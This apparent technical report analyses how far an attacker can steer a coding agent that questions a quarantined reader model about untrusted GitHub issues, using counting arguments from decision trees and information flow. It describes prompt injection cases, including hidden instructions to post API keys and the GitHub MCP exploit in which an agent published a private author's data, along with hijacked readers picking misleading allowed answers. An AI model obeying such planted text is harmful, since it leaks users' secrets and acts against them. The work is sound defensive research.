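# Fixed questions and adaptive follow-ups between a coding agent and a quarantined model: how much more can an attacker steer?

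## How a coding agent questions a model that reads untrusted text

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands and propose changes to a software project. Much of its work starts from text written by strangers. On the code-hosting site GitHub, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a request) on a public project or submit a pull request (a proposed change with a description). An agent told to deal with the open issues has to find out what they say. If they are pasted into the model's input next to the user's instructions, which is the obvious method, the model can't reliably tell the two apart.

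In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in content that a model will read, worded so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bug report about an insecure hash function that also includes a request for a new file called backdoor.py. *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern* (Iskhakov, 2025) describes a version in which a comment that GitHub does not display contains instructions to open a public issue titled "API Keys" and paste in every secret the model can find. Something similar happened in the GitHub MCP exploit, which *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) reconstructs formally. An issue on a public repository contained instructions for an agent to collect information about the repository's author and publish it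 in a pull request. The agent, which could also read the author's private repositories, complied.

Filters that look for suspicious text, and training that teaches a model to ignore it, both help until an attacker studies the specific filter or model. When users are asked to approve each action, they stop reading the approval boxes. So another line of work tries to ensure that the model with the tools never reads the untrusted text, instead of trying to make the model resist it.

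### Two models and a narrow channel

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant in two. A privileged agent takes the user's request and has the tools. A quarantined reader takes the untrusted text and has no tools. Willison assumes the reader has "the potential to go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software with no language model, sits between them.

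Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged agent tells the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1 and returns only that name. When the privileged agent asks for a summary of $VAR1, the controller runs the reader on the stored text and saves the output as $VAR2. The privileged agent then tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user. A malicious email can spoil the summary, but the privileged agent sees only the variable names, so no model with tools reads the email or the summary.

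This works well when the agent only has to move text from one place to another, but fixing a bug is different. Jacob and colleagues point out that if the privileged agent holds the bug report as a variable it cannot open, it has to guess what is broken, possibly in a repository with thousands of files.

Willison had allowed an exception for such cases. If the reader's task is to sort text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the output is one of them and let it through. Later designs allow more kinds of output. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, suggest that a coding agent could see outside documentation only after a reader has turned it into a strictly formatted description of functions, with, for example, method names capped at 30 characters. They claim only that an injection is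 unlikely to survive the formatting. Jacob and colleagues are stricter, and allow only whole numbers, decimals, true/false values and choices from a vetted list of strings. They argue that an instruction needs some free text, which none of these types allows. They also keep lists of values short, since a long enough list of harmless numbers could spell out a message.

In this report, a question's answer set is the list of allowed answers, which might be yes and no or 200 file names. Ordinary software can check that a reply belongs to the answer set, but not that the reply is true.

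### Three ways of asking

Once short answers may pass, someone has to decide what the questions are, and when.

The most rigid arrangement is a fixed list of questions, written before any model reads the untrusted text and asked in full regardless of the answers. In the shopping agent that Jacob and colleagues built, a reader gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for whether it is relevant at all. Their typed summary of a bug report is also a form with set fields. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that uses a separate reader for each file on a disk to answer yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. Fixed lists waste questions. For example, a list written for crashes will ask which function crashed even when the issue is about a spelling mistake, so nearly every question needs a "not applicable" option.

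A committed branching plan avoids the waste by using earlier answers to select the next question. If the issue is a bug report, the agent asks which file; if it is a documentation request, the agent asks which page; otherwise it stops. These questions form a question tree, in which each node is a question, each branch an answer and each leaf a finished exchange. The plan consists of the tree and the actions to take, all written before any model reads the untrusted text. Every question after the first may be an adaptive follow-up, which the agent asks or skips depending on earlier answers, but all the follow-ups are already written.

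Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built an agent of this kind. Its planner runs once per user request, before any tool runs, and writes a complete plan in a small restricted language that includes branching and repetition. A deterministic interpreter carries out the plan and cannot add, drop or reorder steps. Nothing goes back to the planner, not even the reason a checker rejected a plan, because a planner that kept revising until its plan passed would reopen a channel for hostile content. Girrens and Wang contrast this design with agents that call the planner again after each tool output. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, is similar to SPA in that its privileged model writes a program in advance.

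In the loosest arrangement, the privileged agent reads each answer before writing the next question and its answer set. The questions it would ask after every possible sequence of answers still form a tree in a sense, but nobody has written that tree down, and the agent itself has not worked it out.

### Archestra's "Guess Who?" design

Archestra, a company that makes security software for AI agents, provides an example of composed follow-ups. Iskhakov, its chief technology officer, took the idea from the board game Guess Who?, in which players ask yes/no questions to identify the opponent's character. A quarantined reader receives the untrusted text, and the privileged agent asks it multiple-choice questions about the text. The reader may reply only with the number of an option. The questioning continues for "several rounds until the main agent understands enough", and the agent then acts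 on what it has learned.

Iskhakov illustrates the design with the issue about API keys, whose visible part mentions a small typo in the documentation. The agent first asks whether the issue contains a request, and the reader returns 0, for yes. The agent then asks which of five types the request is: bug report, feature request, documentation change, security issue, or other. The reader returns 2, for documentation change. The agent also asks whether the issue mentions specific files and whether it is urgent. The reader returns yes for files, although the sample issue as printed trails off before naming any, and no for urgency. The question about the type of request is a follow-up because it makes sense only once the reader has answered that there is a request.

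"Numbers can't contain instructions!", Iskhakov writes, and concludes that the planted order stays in quarantine, "unable to influence any decisions". The remark about numbers seems right in the sense that the digit 2 can't carry a sentence about publishing keys. But the conclusion about decisions doesn't follow, because the agent decides what to do from the answers. A hijacked reader could have returned 3 for the type and "yes" for urgency, both allowed answers, and the agent would then have treated the input as an urgent security issue in specific files. Whether this causes harm depends on what the agent does about urgent security issues.

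The published exchange cannot settle that, because its reader answered more or less truthfully. It shows that the planted sentence did not reach the coding agent, but it is a single worked example in a vendor's account of its own product, with no success rate given.

The design's limits are also unclear. Iskhakov states no maximum number of rounds. Chi's later company note, *The dual-LLM pattern in 200 words*, allows true/false values, category numbers and "a short string slot the planner explicitly asked for", but doesn't specify a length. The string slot loosens the design, and the argument that numbers have no room for instructions does not cover it. Jacob and colleagues would allow one only if every possible string came from a vetted list.

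The product has also changed. Archestra's *Policy Configuration*, as of April 2026, lists the dual-LLM step as one of four ways to treat a tool's result, alongside trusting the result, marking it untrusted and blocking it. When a user, Dieter_be, asked in the company's Slack channel whether the protection covers every request by default, staff replied that customers turn it on for each tool. By late November 2026, the address of the old dual-LLM documentation led to Archestra's *Guardrails*, which describes a rule-based policy engine. The option there closest to the 2025 design is attest-schema. The agent hands a risky read to a subagent, which must reply in a strict data format that the agent specified, and if the reply fits the format, the agent keeps its trusted status. The page gives no limit on rounds and no list of permitted answer types, so the agent can apparently request any format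 any number of times.

### Who chooses the answers

How much an attacker can steer depends on the assumptions about the reader. In the worst case, the attacker writes the issue and hijacks the reader completely, and so chooses every answer. The privileged agent is honest, meaning that it asks questions to serve the user and never sees the text, and software rejects any reply outside the answer set. In the model that Dongol uses for dual-LLM agents, the attacker picks the reader's answer function, a rule that gives an answer for every possible input. An injection can then only give the agent a wrong answer to use, and cannot add a tool call of its own. The wrong answer can also depend on anything included in the question, such as private data.

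It is reasonable to assume that the attacker completely controls the reader, because the reader is an ordinary language model that has just read the attacker's text, and such models do get hijacked. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks tailored to each defence got past twelve recent defences. The attacker also does not have to foresee the questions. The text of an issue is fixed once posted, but it can contain a policy, such as "answer so that this looks like an urgent security fix", and a hijacked reader can apply that policy to questions the attacker never imagined. Making follow-ups unpredictable by composing them on the spot is therefore not much of a defence.

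A weaker attacker writes the text but faces a reader that answers truthfully about it. This attacker can still mislead the reader. Given a fake report of a fault in the login code, the reader will truthfully answer that it is a bug report and that it concerns the login code. Jacob and colleagues leave such misleading input out of their threat model because, they argue, it does not change the agent's task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly point out that, in their invoice example, a file that tricks the reader into counting it as an invoice achieves no more than a real invoice would have.

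I think the difference between what the two attackers can do depends on the questions. When a question is about the text alone, such as whether the issue names a file, the weaker attacker can get nearly any answer by writing the issue accordingly. The answers only have to be consistent, since a truthful reader will not report that an issue names no file and then that the file is login.py. The weaker attacker has less control when a question tests the text against something the attacker can't change. For example, if the reader also has a clean copy of the source file, the agent can ask whether the file contains the faulty line quoted in the issue. A truthful reader will answer correctly even if the issue misquotes the file, so only an attacker who has hijacked the reader can still choose the answer.

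### Transcripts, questions and actions

"Influence" could mean at least three things here, and adaptivity adds a different amount to each.

A transcript is the full sequence of questions and answers in one exchange. The bits of steering are the base-2 logarithm of the number of transcripts the attacker can bring about, so 16 possible transcripts make 4 bits. The reachable questions are those the attacker could cause the agent to ask by choosing the answers. A question can itself do harm by passing private data to a hijacked reader or offering an option that should not have been included. The reachable actions are the different things the privileged agent could be led to do, including failures. For example, Archestra's 2025 design falls back on asking a human when the questioning breaks down, so an attacker who can make it break down can interrupt the user at will.

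The measures can rank the same two agents differently. Suppose one agent asks two fixed yes/no questions, whether an issue is a bug report and whether it is urgent. The attacker can produce four transcripts, and there are two reachable questions. A second agent branches. If the issue is a bug report, it asks whether the issue concerns the login code, and if not, it asks whether the issue concerns the documentation. There are still four transcripts, or 2 bits of steering, but three reachable questions. Either agent could have more possible actions. If the fixed-list agent does something different for each of its four transcripts, while the branching agent only ever drafts a fix or leaves the issue alone, the branching agent is harder to steer.

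When the coding agent composes follow-ups during the exchange, the number of possible transcripts is still limited as long as the number of rounds and the size of each answer set are capped. But no one can list the reachable questions and actions beforehand, because they depend on what the agent would write in reply to answers it has not yet received. An attacker who controls only a few bits can still do a lot of harm. For example, one bit is enough to choose between closing an issue and merging a pull request if those are the two possible outcomes.

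## Counting what an attacker can reach: lists of questions and trees of questions

An attacker who has hijacked the reader can give any allowed answer to any question. With a fixed list of k questions and b allowed answers to each, the attacker can therefore produce b^k different transcripts. The count is the same if every question after the first depends on the earlier answers. The questions may then differ from branch to branch, but the attacker still answers k of them, with b choices each time.

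A tree can hold more questions than a list, however. A fixed list has k questions, while a full question tree has one first question, b second questions (one for each answer to the first), b^2 third questions, and so on up to b^(k-1), for a total of (b^k - 1)/(b - 1). Five rounds of yes/no questions give the attacker 32 transcripts, or 5 bits of steering, either way, but the tree can hold 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different questions and the list only 5. Two rounds in which each answer is one of 200 file names give 40,000 transcripts either way, with 201 questions in the tree and 2 in the list. These counts, and the others below that apply to coding agents, are this reference's own derivations.

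So if the number of rounds and the answer sets stay the same, adaptivity adds no bits of steering. It does add questions, each of which could be harmful in itself. Someone who checks a committed branching plan of this size may have to read 31 questions instead of 5. If the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wording any given question harmfully, the chance of at least one harmful question is at most 0.5% for a list of five and at most 3.1% for the full tree. An attacker who works out where the harmful question is can choose the answers that lead to it.

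Adaptivity weakens guarantees in statistics in a similar way. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, study machine-learning competitions, in which a contestant submits a model, sees its score on a hidden test set and adjusts the next submission. If the contestant fixes k models in advance and there are n test examples, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(-2ε²n). For contestants who adapt, Blum and Hardt draw the exchange as a tree with a branch for every score the organiser might return, and replace k with the number of models in the whole tree. The contestant still submits only k models, but the guarantee has to cover every model they might have submitted if the scores had been different.

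### Archestra's four questions

Iskhakov's sample exchange has four questions, with 2, 5, 2 and 2 possible answers. As a fixed list, these give 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 40 possible transcripts, or about 5.3 bits of steering. Another sample question in the same article, on whether an issue contains a bug report, has "other" as a third option. If the three yes/no questions also had that option, there would be 135 possible transcripts, or 7.1 bits.

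Branching could lower the count or raise it. If the agent stops when the reader answers that the issue contains no request, that answer leads to only one transcript, and the total falls from 40 to 21. The count could rise because the printed questions are only the ones that followed these particular answers. After "security issue", the agent might have asked a question with fifty options. The figure of 40 therefore applies only to the printed exchange and not to the product as a whole.

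A refusal or an error also counts as an answer, because a hijacked reader can force a rejection whenever it suits the attacker. If the agent notes the failure and carries on, each question has one more answer, and the 40 transcripts become 3 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 162, or 7.3 bits. If the first failure ends the exchange and brings in a human, as in Archestra's fallback, the exchange can break off in 1 way at the first question, 2 at the second, 10 at the third and 20 at the fourth. Adding these to the original 40 gives 73 transcripts, or 6.2 bits. If the agent reacts to slow replies, slowness counts as another answer.

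### Fewer questions for the same job

Holding the number of rounds equal is a little unfair to adaptive questioning, since the usual reason for follow-ups is to need fewer questions. Computer scientists study how many fewer in work on decision-tree complexity. *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2002) surveys the basic model, in which an algorithm computes a yes/no function of a string of hidden bits. It looks at one bit at a time and can use what it has found to choose the next. The function's complexity is the number of bits that the best such algorithm looks at on its worst input, which is the depth of the algorithm's tree. *Power of Decision Trees with Monotone Queries* (2023) also uses a second measure, the number of leaves, which for yes/no questions is at most 2 to the power of the depth. For a questioning agent, depth corresponds to rounds and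 leaves correspond to transcripts.

The address function is the standard example of a function that adaptive algorithms can compute with fewer queries. Its input consists of a short address and a longer string of data bits. The address gives the position of one data bit, and the function outputs that bit. With 4 address bits there are 16 positions, so the input has 20 bits. An adaptive algorithm reads the address and then the data bit at that position, which takes 5 queries. *Towards Optimal Separations between Quantum and Randomized Query Complexities* (2019) gives the general figure of d + 1 queries for d address bits.

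A fixed list must include all 20 bits. *Nonadaptive quantum query complexity* (Montanaro, 2010) gives a short proof for any function that depends on all of its bits. For every bit, there is some input on which flipping that bit alone changes the output. If the list omits that bit, the algorithm gets the same answers before and after the flip, so it gives the same output and is wrong on one of the two inputs. In the address function, a data bit matters when the address points to it, and an address bit matters when the two positions it chooses between hold different values.

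A coding agent is in a similar position when it needs to know which file an issue is about and then one fact about that file, such as whether the reported fault loses data. With 16 files, four yes/no questions identify the file and a fifth establishes the fact. A fixed list needs the same four questions plus the data-loss question for each of the 16 files, 20 in total, because the relevant file isn't known in advance. A hijacked reader can produce 2^20 = 1,048,576 different transcripts with the fixed list and 32 with the tree, so for this job the agent with the fixed list is exposed to 20 bits of steering and the adaptive agent to 5. The same 20 questions are reachable in both cases. The tree has 31 nodes, but the 15 nodes in the first four rounds contain only four different questions, and the other 16 are the data-loss questions.

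Most of the extra steering that the fixed list allows comes from answers the agent doesn't need. Ordinary software could keep the fixed list, wait for all 20 answers, and pass on only the file and the answer for that file. The privileged agent would then see one of 32 transcripts, as with the tree, and the reader would never receive a question that depended on an earlier answer. Fifteen of the questions would be wasted, but that probably matters little when each one is a short call to a small model.

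The comparison with the address function has a weakness, though. A query in the mathematical model returns one fixed bit, but a language model that reads the whole issue can do the branching itself by answering "does the fault lose data in whichever file the issue is about?" With that wording, five fixed questions are enough. A follow-up is harder to avoid when it depends on information the reader doesn't have. For example, once the answer is login.py, the agent can open its own trusted copy of the file and offer the names of the file's 12 functions as the next answer set. A fixed list would have to include the functions of every file.

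### When the reader tells the truth

The equality between lists and trees can fail for the weaker kind of attacker, who writes the issue but faces a truthful reader. Suppose the questions have the form "does the fault affect more than t files?" and the attacker can describe a fault that affects any number of files from 0 to 31. A fixed list might use thresholds of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Truthful answers are yes up to some point and no after it, so only six patterns of answers are possible. In general, k thresholds give k + 1 patterns.

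Bisection does much better. The agent asks whether the fault affects more than 15 files, then more than 23 or more than 7 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. After five questions it has the exact number, and each of the 32 possible numbers leads to a different transcript. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (Alon, Livni and colleagues, 2018) uses this tree of questions in a proof and shows that a tree of height t sends 2^t thresholds to 2^t different leaves.

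| Questions | Fixed thresholds, truthful reader | Bisection, truthful reader | Either one, hijacked reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 transcripts | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Here, adaptivity raises the steering available to an attacker who can only write the issue from 3.5 bits to 10 with ten questions, but the agent also learns much more. Montanaro notes that a fixed list can identify which of several possibilities is true only if every pair of them differs on at least one listed question. The numbers 12 and 13 differ only on "more than 12?", so a fixed list that identifies the exact number needs all 31 thresholds. Truthful answers to those 31 questions form 32 patterns, the same number as with bisection.

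A hijacked reader could give 2^31 patterns of answers to that longer list, more than two billion. Nearly all of them are impossible, since a fault that affects more than 20 files also affects more than 10. Software can reject any pattern in which a yes comes after a no, which leaves the attacker with 32 patterns plus the rejection. Bisection allows no such check, because every string of five answers fits some number. The extra questions in a fixed list can therefore help catch false answers that are inconsistent, but not false answers that all fit the same wrong number.

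How much adaptivity multiplies the number of truthful transcripts depends on the kind of question. *Littlestone and VC-dimension of families of zero sets* (Guingona, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives the relevant definitions for yes/no questions. In terms of issues and questions, the VC dimension is the length of the longest fixed list of questions for which the attacker can obtain every pattern of answers by writing a suitable issue. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest full tree of questions in which the attacker can reach every leaf by writing a suitable issue. A fixed list is a tree with the same question at every node of a given level, so the Littlestone dimension is at least as large as the VC dimension.

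The same formula limits the number of transcripts for fixed lists and trees. Let d be the VC dimension for a fixed list or the Littlestone dimension for a tree. Then k questions give at most C(k,0) + C(k,1) + ... + C(k,d) transcripts, where C(k,i) is the number of ways to pick i things out of k. For d = 2 and ten questions, the limit is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 transcripts, while a hijacked reader could produce 1,024.

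Bhaskar proved the bound for trees in *Thicket Density* (2017). The answer to the first question splits the possible issues into a yes group and a no group. The two groups can't both have dimension d, because placing the first question on top of two full trees of depth d would make a full tree of depth d + 1. So one group has dimension at most d - 1. Adding the bounds for the two smaller trees gives the bound for the whole tree, as in Pascal's triangle. Walker (2022), in *Tree Dimension and the Sauer-Shelah Dichotomy*, derives the results for lists and trees from a single theorem about sets of leaves, which helps explain why the formulas match.

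Threshold questions have a VC dimension of 1, so a fixed list of k questions has at most k + 1 answer patterns. Their Littlestone dimension grows without limit as the range of numbers grows, so bisection can keep doubling the number of possible transcripts with each question. For "is the fault in file X?", both dimensions are 1 when each issue concerns at most one file. A yes for one file means a no for every other, so the agent sees at most one yes, and k questions give at most k + 1 truthful transcripts whether or not the agent adapts.

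Guingona and colleagues prove a more general result. For tests of whether a weighted sum of d independent quantities is exactly zero, the VC and Littlestone dimensions are both d - 1. For tests of whether such a sum is positive, the VC dimension is d but the Littlestone dimension is usually infinite. Roughly, adaptivity can greatly increase the number of truthful transcripts when questions ask whether a quantity exceeds some value, but only slightly when they ask whether it equals that value.

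A designer can't avoid this by leaving out the words "more than". Alon and colleagues give a version of a theorem by Shelah showing that any family of questions with Littlestone dimension d contains at least log2 d thresholds, rounded down. So if trees of any depth can be filled with truthful transcripts, the questions contain some kind of ordering. For a coding agent, this could be an ordering by line number, date, software version, or alphabetical file name.

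### Larger answer sets and the budget rule

A follow-up can also add transcripts by having more possible answers than the question it replaces. For example, an agent might ask two fixed questions, whether an issue is a bug report or a documentation request and whether it is urgent. The attacker can then choose among 4 transcripts, or 2 bits. If the agent instead follows up a bug report by asking which of 200 files is at fault, and still asks about urgency for a documentation request, the attacker can choose among 200 + 2 = 202 transcripts, or about 7.7 bits.

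Most of this comes from the list of 200 files rather than from adaptivity. A fixed list that collects the same information needs three questions, on the type of issue, the file and the urgency, with "not applicable" added as an answer to the last two. That gives 2 × 201 × 3 = 1,206 possible transcripts, or 10.2 bits, unless software rejects the combinations that make no sense. But an agent that writes its own follow-ups also chooses how many answers each one allows after the attacker has started answering, so the attacker can look for the branch where the agent offers the longest list.

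A budget prevents this by limiting the product of the answer-set sizes along each path from the first question to the end of the exchange. If no path's product exceeds 2^B, there are at most 2^B transcripts, however the agent chooses its questions.

The proof gives the first question a weight of 1 and splits it equally among the answers. It then splits each share equally among the answers to the next question on that branch, and continues until every path has ended. Each transcript ends up with a share of 1 divided by the product along its path. Splitting doesn't change the total, so the shares add up to 1, a result called Kraft's equality in coding theory. If every product is at most 2^B, every share is at least 1/2^B, so there can be at most 2^B transcripts. In the example with 200 files, each of the 200 bug-report transcripts has a share of 1/400 and each of the two documentation transcripts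 has 1/4, which add up to 1. The rule's limit there is 400 transcripts, and the actual number is 202.

Software can enforce the budget without access to the tree. It starts with B bits. Before each question, it deducts the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, counting failure as one, and it blocks any question that needs more bits than remain. Ten bits allow six yes/no questions, or one question that picks among 200 files and one yes/no question. A privacy filter in differential privacy similarly tracks how much an analysis has revealed. The agent can still word its questions freely, which is convenient but means the budget does little to prevent harmful questions. If failures didn't count, ten bits would allow ten yes/no questions in a row, and the tree could contain 1,023 different questions.

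The application to coding agents is this reference's own, but the counting argument has precedents in statistics. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that if the results of earlier steps in an analysis fit into k bits, the next step has at most 2^k possible inputs. If that step would fail with probability β on any fixed input, it fails with probability at most 2^k × β when its input depends on earlier results. For 10 bits and a failure rate of one in a million, that is about 0.1%.

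The budget rule can overstate the count by a lot. Suppose an agent goes through a list of 20 yes/no warning signs and hands the issue to a human at the second yes. The longest paths through this tree have 20 answers, so the rule gives 2^20 transcripts. In fact there is 1 transcript with no yes, 20 with one yes and 190 with two, which makes 211, or 7.7 bits. Someone who has the whole tree can count the leaves. Without the tree, software can assign different numbers of bits to different answers. The proof still works if the weight is split unequally, as long as the shares for the answers to each question add up to 1. If no gets 0.9 of the weight and yes gets 0.1, a no counts as 0.15 bits and a yes as 3.3. The path with the largest total, 18 noes and 2 yeses, then comes to 9.4 bits, so there can be at most 666 transcripts.

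Blum and Hardt use the same effect to keep their tree small. Their leaderboard displays a new score only if it beats the contestant's best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. A list of the few submissions that changed the score, with the new scores, is enough to describe a path. With a margin of 0.1 and 100 submissions, their formula gives about 144 bits, compared with about 346 if every submission returned its own score to the nearest tenth. Hardt and Recht repeat the argument in their textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

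*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent a looser budget. A model that reads untrusted issues can watch the privileged agent's progress and send it a short free-text hint before each step. In the paper's main coding test, a hint could have up to 100 characters. With the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard, that is about 657 bits, and the agent can receive another hint at the next step. So the cap doesn't usefully limit the number of possible transcripts. The design relies instead on the observation that strong models rarely fall for short injections, and on a detector that screens each hint.

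Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent solved 62.5% of 232 bug-fixing tasks with planted instructions, while a version that got no messages from the reader solved none. The planted instructions succeeded against an undefended agent 97% of the time and never against Twin Agent. In a stronger attack, Hu and colleagues searched for persuasive hints and made the reader copy them out. The reader did so every time, and the privileged agent carried out the malicious action in 11 of the 232 tasks. The attack never worked again when they reran those 11 tasks five times each, which suggests that luck played a large part.

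Raising the cap from 50 to 200 characters increased both the share of tasks solved and the success of attacks. One would expect this trade-off from a message budget, but the evidence is limited because Hu and colleagues measured usefulness on 20 tasks and repeated the attack search ten times. They also say that their design has no formal guarantee.

### From transcripts to actions

The privileged agent's actions depend on the user's request, the trusted files it reads, the random numbers a language model uses to pick its words, and the transcript. If everything except the transcript is fixed, each transcript leads to exactly one course of action. Different transcripts may lead to the same action, so the number of reachable actions is at most the number of transcripts, and a budget of B bits limits both. This limit holds however cleverly the hijacked reader picks its answers, because any strategy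 ends at one of the leaves.

Without fixed randomness, the same transcript may lead to a code change on one run and a comment on the next. The limit then holds separately for each setting of the random numbers, so more actions will turn up over many runs. An attacker doesn't choose the random numbers, but one who can post the same issue fifty times gets fifty draws. If the agent remembers earlier exchanges, repeated posting also multiplies the budget, so ten issues with B bits each give the attacker 10B bits in total.

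In practice, the other inputs often can't all be trusted. Hu and colleagues let their privileged agent read the repository and the output of its own commands, and treat only the issue as untrusted. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but open-source repositories contain a lot of code from strangers. If an attacker got a misleading comment into a source file last year, the privileged agent may read it directly, and a count of questions and answers would leave it out.

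Security researchers were measuring influence by counting outcomes well before language models had tools. In *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence*, Newsome, McCamant and Song (2009) defined an attacker's influence on a program as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different values that the attacker's input can give to one of the program's outputs. They applied this measure to dynamic taint analysis, which follows data from the network through a running program and raises an alarm if the data affects where the program jumps next. Many such alarms are false, because a program may legitimately use a request to choose among a few of its own routines. The researchers used automated logic solvers to count the possible destinations, or to estimate their number within narrow bounds. The measure separated real attacks from false alarms when they tested it on alarms from vulnerable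 network servers, including ones that the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms had attacked.

Their measure counts outcomes, so it is closer to a count of reachable actions than a count of transcripts. It works for jump destinations because a proper choice among a few routines gives an attacker only a few bits of influence, while control of a whole 32-bit address gives close to 32. A coding agent's actions have no such gap, since merging a malicious pull request can take a single bit. The solvers could also use the program's exact instructions, whereas nobody can yet derive a language model's possible actions from its weights in the same way. For a coding agent, the practical choices are therefore to limit the transcripts or to have software enforce a short list of permitted actions.

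## What information theory says about adaptive questioning

Security researchers have long studied adaptive questioning, but usually with the attacker asking the questions. The attacker sends chosen messages to a device, or queries to a database, and tries to work out a secret from the replies. Work on quantitative information flow measures how much such an attacker learns, and compares attackers who choose each query based on earlier replies with attackers who write all their queries beforehand. Some of its results also apply to a coding agent that questions a hijacked reader, but others mean nearly the opposite in that setting.

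*An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) presents an early model of the adaptive attacker. The attacker tries to learn a cryptographic key by choosing messages and measuring, for example, how long a device takes to process each one. Each message sorts the possible keys into blocks, where all keys in a block lead to the same measurement, so the measurement reveals which block contains the real key. The model represents an attack as a tree in which each node is a set of possible keys, and the sets narrow along each branch.

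Köpf and Basin give a small example with four keys and three possible queries. One query separates key 1 from the rest, another separates keys 1 and 2 from keys 3 and 4, and the third separates key 4 from the rest. An adaptive attacker starts with the even split, then picks the query that separates the two remaining keys, and always finds the key in two steps. A fixed list needs all three queries, because with any two of them the attacker can't tell some pair of keys apart. In simulated arithmetic circuits, Köpf and Basin found that one timing measurement left part of the key unknown and a second could reveal the rest.

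Adapting doesn't always help this much. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, teaches the same model with a password checker. A rejected guess rules out only itself, so the replies give the attacker no reason to change the order of guesses, only a reason to stop after a success. Bultan calls an efficient brute-force attack adaptive because it never repeats a guess, but a list of distinct guesses written in advance has the same property. In other systems, however, Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, report side channels where attackers who adapt their messages extract strictly more information from the same number of measurements.

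### Secrets, actions and observations

In *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, Boreale and Pampaloni (2015) extended this model to unreliable answers and asked how large the gap can be. Their model has a finite set of secrets, a finite set of actions (the queries) and a finite set of observations (the answers). For each action a, a table gives p_a(y|x), the probability of observing y when the secret is x. The attacker knows these tables and starts with a probability for each secret. The system has no memory, so each answer depends only on the secret and the current query.

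A strategy is a rule that takes the observations so far and returns the next action. It can be drawn as a question tree, and the strategy's length is the number of actions on the tree's longest path. A strategy is non-adaptive if the next action depends only on the number of observations so far, which makes the tree a list.

The information that a strategy σ leaks is the average drop in uncertainty about the secret:

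I_σ = U(prior) - Σ_y p_σ(y) × U(p_σ(·|y))

Here y runs over complete sequences of observations, and p_σ(·|y) is the attacker's updated belief after seeing y. U can be any continuous, concave measure of uncertainty. Concave means that choosing at random between two probability distributions gives at least as much uncertainty as the two have on average. Examples include Shannon entropy, in bits, and the chance that the attacker's best guess is wrong. Because U is concave, an extra observation never increases uncertainty on average, provided the tables describe the answers correctly.

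### Envelopes and hospital records

The envelope example shows how much adaptivity can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Someone puts a secret bit in one of N numbered envelopes. Each of the remaining envelopes contains a note with the number of the envelope that holds the bit. An adaptive attacker opens any envelope and, if it contains a number, opens the envelope with that number, so the attacker needs at most two openings. A non-adaptive attacker can't use the notes and has to open the envelopes one by one.

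Boreale and Pampaloni give the length of the fixed list as N - 1, but an attacker who wants to be certain of learning the bit needs all N. The bit might be in the one envelope left off the list, and the other notes would then reveal its location but not its value. The address function discussed earlier has the same structure.

Their other example is a hospital table with ten patients and no names. The attacker wants to know which row belongs to a certain John Doe, and can ask a truthful source for Doe's ZIP code, age and discharge date. Without the column for diseases, the table is:

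| Patients | ZIP code | Age | Discharge date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | z1 | 65 | d2 |
| 3 | z1 | 67 | d2 |
| 4, 5 | z1 | 68 | d1 |
| 6 | z3 | 66 | d2 |
| 7 | z3 | 67 | d2 |
| 8 | z3 | 31 | d2 |
| 9 | z2 | 30 | d3 |
| 10 | z2 | 31 | d3 |

With ten equally likely rows, the attacker starts with log2 10 = 3.322 bits of uncertainty. Suppose the source allows two queries. In the paper's adaptive strategy, the attacker queries the ZIP code first, then the age if the answer is z3 or the discharge date if it is z1. The answers identify patients 6, 7 and 8, but don't distinguish among patients 1, 2 and 3, between 4 and 5, or between 9 and 10. The remaining uncertainty is 0.3 × 1.585 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.875 bits, so the strategy leaks about 2.45 bits. The attacker's chance of guessing the right row rises from 10% to 60%.

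A fixed list of all three queries leaks 2.92 bits, failing only to distinguish patient 1 from 2 and patient 4 from 5. Boreale and Pampaloni use this to show that a fixed list only one query longer can beat an adaptive strategy. The comparison favors the list because, as they acknowledge, the adaptive strategy is not optimal. Their table also shows that the fixed pair of ZIP code and age already leaks 2.92 bits, so two well-chosen questions don't need to be adaptive in this example.

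Adaptivity helps a little if the source is noisy. In a second version, the source adds -1, 0 or +1 to each age at random, and the best two-query strategy leaks about 2.4 bits. In that strategy, the attacker asks for the age first, then for the discharge date if the reported age is 68 and for the ZIP code otherwise. By my calculation from the table, this leaks 2.405 bits, compared with 2.380 for always asking for age and ZIP code.

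### Turning a tree into a list

Theorem 4.5 in the paper limits how many actions adaptivity can save. For any adaptive strategy of length l that uses r different actions across its tree, some fixed list of r × l actions leaks at least as much.

The proof builds the list by repeating each of the r actions l times. No path through the tree can use an action more than l times, so the list contains every query that any path could make. The order of the queries doesn't matter, because the answers are independent once the secret is fixed. Someone holding all the answers could trace the path that the adaptive strategy would have taken and recover the same observations. By concavity, the leftover answers cannot increase uncertainty on average.

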